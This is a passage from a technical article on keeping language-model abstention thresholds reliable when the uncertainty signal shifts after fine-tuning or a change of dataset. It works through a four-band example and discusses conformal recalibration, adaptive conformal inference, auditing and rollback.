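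The effect on the probes also depended on the dataset. They got worse for all three models on NQ-Open, but on TriviaQA the Llama probe improved from 0.809 to 0.864. Fine-tuning all the weights improved semantic entropy and whole-answer probability in all nine model-dataset pairs.

Hu and colleagues link the gains to less variation in answer length. Prompting the original Llama model with examples of short answers didn't reproduce the gains on NQ-Open or TriviaQA. On SQuAD, where the answer appears in a supplied passage, the same prompting raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.715 to 0.767, so a change of format may explain part of the improvement there.

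These results don't settle what reinforcement learning does to signals such as hedging, because the models wrote only short answers. The researchers also fitted a new probe for each version of a model, so their figures show how well errors could be predicted after refitting. A probe left unchanged through the fine-tuning could do worse.

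## What happens to risk and coverage when the signal shifts

A threshold depends on how the signal was related to errors when the designer chose it. Further training can change that relation, and so can a new prompt or a new kind of question. Suppose a developer updates the model in the four-band example. The base error rate is still 20%, but half of the wrong answers in bands C and D (36 and 45) now come with reasoning text that puts them in band A:

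| Band | Questions before | Wrong before | Questions after | Wrong after | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 8 | 481 | 89 | 18.5% |
| B | 300 | 30 | 300 | 30 | 10% |
| C | 200 | 72 | 164 | 36 | 22% |
| D | 100 | 90 | 55 | 45 | 81.8% |

The old rule still accepts A and B. It now gives 781 answers, up from 700, and 119 of them are wrong, up from 38. Coverage rises from 70% to 78.1%, but selective error rises from 5.4% to 15.2% and marginal error from 3.8% to 11.9%. The signal's AUROC falls from 0.883 to 0.595.

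Without new labels, an operator sees only apparent improvements, because the system answers more questions and the average error signal is lower. Chow's method of computing errors from the rejection rate would reinforce this false impression. With the old error rates for A and B, it gives a marginal error of 0.02 × 0.481 + 0.10 × 0.300 = 4.0%, which implies a selective error of 5.1%, slightly lower than before the update.

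A real improvement could produce the same band sizes. If the update had corrected those 81 answers, band A would also have grown to 481 questions, and selective error would have fallen to 38 / 781 = 4.9%. The operator can't distinguish the two updates using the signal alone.

### What recalibration can recover

To recalibrate, the designer measures the new error rates on fresh labelled cases and chooses a new rule. With a 10% limit on selective error, the best rule before the update answered 82% of the questions. The best rule after it answers 30%, by accepting only band B. No ordinary threshold can do this, because a threshold that accepts B also accepts A. No choice of bands can meet a 5% limit, since even the safest band has a 10% error rate.

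A perfect signal could still answer 842 questions within the 5% limit, so the whole loss comes from the ranking.

If the operator responded to complaints by tightening the threshold to accept only band A, selective error would rise from 15.2% to 18.5%.

The damage is harder to see under the other formulations. With penalties of 5 for a wrong answer and 1 for abstaining, the best rule still accepts A and B because both error rates are below 20%. Recalibration doesn't change which questions are accepted, so the total penalty remains 814 instead of 490. With a 5% limit on marginal error, the system can accept about 270 of the 481 questions in band A, with 50 wrong answers. This meets the limit, but 18.5% of the answers given are wrong.

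### How much the error can grow

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any event. One such event is that the system accepts an answer and the answer is wrong. Its probability is the marginal error, so if the threshold stays the same:

new marginal error ≤ old marginal error + total variation distance

For a table of counts, the distance is half the sum of the absolute changes, divided by the number of cases. In the example, the number of wrong answers rises by 81 in A and falls by 36 in C and 45 in D, so the distance is ½ × 162 / 1,000 = 8.1%. Marginal error rises by exactly that much, from 3.8% to 11.9%, because every answer that moves is wrong and crosses the threshold in the harmful direction. Dividing the bound on marginal error by the new coverage gives the bound on selective error, 11.9 / 78.1 = 15.2%.

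*Continual Calibration* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) uses the same argument for conformal prediction sets. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a more general bound for conformal risk control, which allows each calibration case to have its own distribution and adds up the distances for all the cases. With 400 cases at a distance of 0.081 each, the sum is 32.4, so the bound is uninformative for an error rate, which can't exceed 1. When all the calibration cases come from one distribution, the simpler argument applies, and the expected marginal error is at most the old limit plus 8.1 percentage points.

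The distance depends on both the signal and whether each answer is right, so computing it requires labels. The change in band sizes gives only a lower bound on it. Suppose that, in addition to the 81 wrong answers moving into A, 81 right answers moved from A to C and D. Every band would keep its original size, and coverage would stay at 70%, but selective error would be 17%. Monitoring the signal alone can therefore reveal a shift, but it can't rule one out.

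### Measured effects of fine-tuning and missing evidence

Shihab and colleagues fine-tuned five language models on sequences of mostly classification and multiple-choice tasks and kept the old conformal thresholds. The prediction sets should have contained the right label 90% of the time. In the worst case, for Llama-3 8B, the share that did fell from 92% to 61% over five tasks. Accuracy stayed within three points of its starting value, so ordinary accuracy tests would have missed most of the drop.

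An even more dramatic-looking result comes from a model that was no better than guessing at the start. Pythia-1.4B began with 30% accuracy on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another and has three possible answers. After the model learned an unrelated task, the share on MNLI fell from 87% to 34%.

On the hardest sequence, the researchers compared several ways to repair the thresholds for Llama-3 8B:

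| Method | Points below the target |
|---|---|
| Keep the old thresholds | 33.1 |
| One new threshold from the latest task | 12.8 |
| Temperature scaling for each task | 11.4 |
| One new threshold from all tasks together | 5.6 |
| A new threshold for each task, from 200 cases | 1.8 |
| A new threshold for each task, from 1,000 fresh cases | 1.1 |

With 50 cases per task, the shortfall was 4.8 points. One threshold for all tasks did worse than separate ones because it guarantees the target rate only for the tasks combined, not for each task. Training methods designed to preserve accuracy on earlier tasks didn't solve the problem. The best of them lost only 1.7 points of accuracy, but its prediction sets still fell 22.8 points short of the target rate.

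These experiments used prediction sets and supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show how far reinforcement learning would shift a signal read from reasoning text. Recalibration is also easier here than in the four-band example, because a prediction set can add labels, whereas an abstention rule with a poor ranking has to withhold answers.

Some thresholds keep the error rate steadier after a shift. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (Ortiz, 2026) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 300 questions about videos, first with up to 18 frames per video and then with 6. The median stated confidence was 0.9 both times, which Ortiz takes as evidence that the model doesn't detect when it lacks information. But enough answers dropped below the same threshold to keep selective error at about 9%, while coverage fell from 63.7% to 53.7%.

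### Reweighting by inputs

If only the mix of questions changes, old labels remain useful. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) gives each calibration case a weight:

weight = (probability of this input among new cases) / (probability of this input among calibration cases)

In the harder mix used earlier, the bands keep their error rates but contain 200, 300, 300 and 200 questions, so the weights are 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. The reweighted selective error for A and B is (0.5 × 8 + 30) / (0.5 × 400 + 300) = 6.8%, which is the true rate for the harder mix.

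This works under covariate shift, which *KMM-CP* (2026) describes as the assumption that the distribution of inputs may change but the distribution of labels for a given input stays the same. Every kind of new input must also have been possible in the calibration data. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) adds that the designer must know the weights or estimate them very accurately.

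The model update breaks the assumption. The questions haven't changed, so every weight is 1, the threshold stays where it was, and the selective error is 15.2%. Treating the reasoning text as part of the input doesn't help, because text that used to accompany a wrong answer 2% of the time now does so 18.5% of the time. Reweighting by band size would raise the weight of band A to 1.2 and give an estimated selective error of 5.1%, which is misleadingly low, as in Chow's calculation. Rabanser and Papernot recommend importance weighting as one remedy for data shift, but it has this limitation too.

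Even when the assumption holds, unequal weights make the estimate less precise. With weights of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, 400 calibration cases give about as much precision as 320 equally weighted ones. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, describes a rare group of inputs that is 21 times as common among the new cases as in the calibration set. A bound based on the largest weight is as loose as if the calibration set were 21 times smaller. Pournaderi's bound depends instead on how much the weights vary overall and on the average of the largest ones, so a tiny group with a large weight loosens it less.

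### Giving old cases less weight

*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) makes no assumption about what has changed. The designer fixes the weights in advance, and the guarantee becomes weaker by at most:

sum over calibration cases of (share of the total weight) × (effect of swapping this case with the new one)

The effect of a swap is the total variation distance between the distributions of the whole dataset before and after it. If the data are exchangeable, this distance is zero and the weights do no harm. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) suggests giving more weight to recent cases, and *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the approach to other losses, including wrong answers.

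Suppose the designer has 400 labelled cases from before the update and 100 from after it. For independent cases at a distance d, the effect of a swap is at most 2d − d², or 15.5% in the example. Each recent case has a weight of 1, as does the new case itself:

| Weight of each old case | Share of weight on old cases | Largest possible excess over the limit | Equivalent number of equally weighted cases |
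|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 12.4 points | 500 |
| 0.1 | 28% | 4.4 points | 188 |
| 0 | 0% | 0 points | 100 |

Lowering the weight of old cases reduces the possible excess but leaves less data. The designer must also choose the weights without knowing the distance. After a clear break, such as a model update, discarding the old cases is usually simplest. Weights are more useful for gradual change, where last month's cases still roughly resemble current ones.

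### Adjusting the limit after every answer

Adaptive conformal inference, the method of Gibbs and Candès, uses feedback instead of a model of the shift. In an abstention system, it would keep a working limit on marginal error, use recent cases to find the matching threshold, and update the limit after every question:

new working limit = old working limit + γ × (α − error)

Here α is the target and γ is the step size. The error is 1 if the system answered wrongly and 0 if it answered correctly or abstained. With a target of 5% and a step of 0.005, a wrong answer lowers the working limit by 0.00475, and any other outcome raises it by 0.00025. If the limit falls to zero or below, the system abstains until the limit rises above zero.

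Gibbs and Candès prove, with no assumption about the data, that after T predictions the observed error rate is within (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT) of the target, where α₁ is the starting limit and γ is the step size. With a starting limit of 5% and a step size of 0.005, the bound is 191 / T, or 19.1 percentage points after 1,000 predictions.

An abstention system needs only an upper bound on wrong answers, which is much tighter. The working limit can't fall below −γ, because the system stops answering at zero. The system therefore gives at most αT + (α₁ + γ) / γ wrong answers to the first T questions, which is 0.05T + 11 with these settings. For the first 1,000 questions, that is at most 61 wrong answers, however the signal shifts.

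But this limits marginal error. After the update in the four-band example, the method would settle on about 270 accepted questions per 1,000, all from band A, with 18.5% of the answers wrong. The method also needs prompt feedback on every answer the system gives. If reviewers check only 2% of the answers, collecting the same amount of feedback takes 50 times as many questions.

Gibbs and Candès tested their method by forecasting stock price volatility. Ordinary conformal intervals failed for Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive ones stayed close to their 90% target over two-year windows. With a small step size, the method adapts slowly, and with a large one, the limit swings back and forth. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) lists several later methods for this problem. *Conformal Inference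 for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) notes that much of the original theory also assumes the model and the reference set of scores are fixed, which makes little sense when both should be updated.

### Thresholds moved to new datasets

In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte kept the models the same but applied thresholds calibrated on news articles to social media or Wikipedia, and thresholds calibrated on trivia questions to questions typed into Google. The thresholds were meant to keep the average loss of the released answers to at most 0.10, but they failed in 14 of 16 pairings of a model with a new dataset. In the other two, the system released almost nothing. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average loss was 0.34 on Wikipedia and 0.52 on the Google questions.

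The experiment doesn't separate two possible causes of the failures. The signal's meaning may have changed, but the new tasks were also much harder, with base losses of 0.40 to 0.84. Even with a perfect signal, the policy would have had to abstain on 33% to 83% of cases. In the four-band example, by contrast, the base error rate never changes.

Kotte also built a monitor that is given the outcome of every answer, including those it withholds, and releases answers only at thresholds it can certify. In the 16 pairings, it certified no threshold and abstained on everything, so it never exceeded the limit. With a looser limit of 40%, it answered 56% of the social media cases for one model and stayed within the limit.

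The paper reports that adaptive conformal inference also failed in 14 of the 16 pairings, but its update runs in the wrong direction. The system releases answers whose confidence score is above a cut-off, and the update is:

new cut-off = old cut-off + γ × (α − loss)

With a cut-off of 0.80, a step of 0.01 and a 10% limit, a wrong answer lowers the cut-off to 0.791, so the system releases more answers after a mistake. The appendix repeats the formula in its pseudocode and proof. Unless the code differs from the printed version, neither these failures nor the better results that Kotte reports for gradual shifts are evidence of how well the method of Gibbs and Candès works.

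*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) also applies a confidence model calibrated on trivia questions to Google questions without refitting it, and acknowledges that this gives no finite-sample guarantee.

### Guarantees for a model that is still learning

Some organizations keep training a model while they use it. In *Conformal Selective Acting*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) give the example of a hospital that updates its medical assistant every week and has promised that at most 5% of released answers will fail an automatic check. They point out that a test based on an old signal doesn't carry over to later rounds, because each update changes both the signal and the answers.

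The method runs a betting test, like the one described earlier, for each of 15 thresholds. After each round, a program checks the answer, and the method updates the money in every test whose threshold would have accepted that answer. The system uses the loosest threshold that has passed its test and abstains if none has. The model may change between rounds, as long as the signal for the next answer is fixed before that answer's outcome is known.

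In five experiments with continuing training, the method never exceeded its selective error limit in 100 runs and answered at least half of the questions, though the limits were loose, at 15% to 40%. In 16 tests with deliberately unfavorable orderings of the questions, it again never exceeded the limit, but in nine of them it answered no questions. Adaptive conformal inference exceeded the limit at some point in 15 of the 16. The comparison puts adaptive conformal inference at a disadvantage, because its guarantee covers long-run marginal error, while the test required selective error to stay within the limit at all times.

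The method needs a reliable check in every round, even for withheld answers. It is mainly useful when the result of the check arrives after the answer would be released, because with an earlier result the system could withhold every answer that fails. The proof must also allow for how much the error rates can drift while a certificate is in use.

Past results can support a guarantee about future errors only if conditions don't change too much in between, so some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Kotte proves that a system that learns only the outcomes of released answers can't guarantee its error rate under arbitrary shift, because an adversary can make the first released answer wrong. An adversary could do the same to a system that sees every outcome.

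### Recalibrating after every update

It is safest to treat the model, the prompt, the sampling settings and the program that computes the signal as a single fixed system. Changing any of them creates a new system that needs its own threshold. If a commercial service returns only a summary of the model's reasoning, the summarization method is also part of the system, and the provider may change it without notice.

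The designer can reuse the calibration questions if nobody has trained on them or used them to choose between versions. The new system has to answer them, and the grader has to mark its answers. Shihab and colleagues got within two points of their target with 200 cases per task. A guarantee on selective error may need more cases, because selective error is measured only on accepted answers.

Repeated recalibration also raises the chance of certifying an unsafe threshold at least once. If each of 12 monthly updates has a 10% chance of doing so, and these chances are independent, the chance over the year is 72%. Dividing the 10% allowance equally among the 12 updates keeps the yearly chance at or below 10%. With a 5% limit on selective error, each update then needs at least 94 accepted answers without an error to certify a threshold, instead of 45.

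### Auditing accepted answers

Between updates, reviewers should check a random sample of the accepted answers, since verdicts on deferred cases reveal little about errors among the accepted ones. If 299 sampled answers contain no errors, the designer can be 95% confident that at most 1% of the answers accepted in that period were wrong, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. For a 5% limit, a sample of 59 answers with no errors is enough.

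Auditing each band separately detects some shifts sooner. Band A should have an error rate of 2%, so a designer might set an alarm for rates above 5%. The alarm can be a betting test that starts with 1 unit of money, multiplies it by 2.9 after each wrong answer and by 0.9 after each right one, and sounds at 20 units. As long as the true error rate is at most 5%, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the test runs. At the new rate of 18.5%, the alarm sounds after about 30 audited answers from band A on average. Kotte's appendix gives a general version of this test that needs labels only for released answers.

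### Comparing the text with another signal

A signal that doesn't come from the reasoning text can give a warning before any labels arrive. Suppose that a probe of the model's activations flags 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones in every band. It flags 11% of the answers in band A before the update and 19% afterwards, because the number of wrong answers in A has risen from 8 to 89. If the update had corrected the 81 additional answers, the share would have stayed at about 11%. The probe can therefore distinguish these two updates, even though they produce the same band sizes.

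Comparing two signals to detect a shift works only if the update leaves the second signal unchanged, and fine-tuning can also affect probes and token probabilities. A jump in disagreement is a good reason to start an audit, but continued agreement may mean that both signals have shifted together. A separate model that reads only the question and the answer is less exposed to the update, although it can still share the first model's mistakes.

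### Deciding in advance when to stop

The designer should set the alarm level, the audit size and the response before deployment. Otherwise, rising coverage gives people a reason to dismiss the first few errors. The response needs careful thought because a stricter threshold, the obvious choice, can raise selective error, as it does in the four-band example.

A better response is to return to the last certified version of the whole unit, including its old threshold. That version's guarantee still applies if the questions haven't changed. If they have, or if the old version is no longer available, the system should stop answering until the designer has recalibrated it. Staff who normally handle 300 of every 1,000 questions would then receive all 1,000, so the plan must also specify which questions they take first and which go unanswered.
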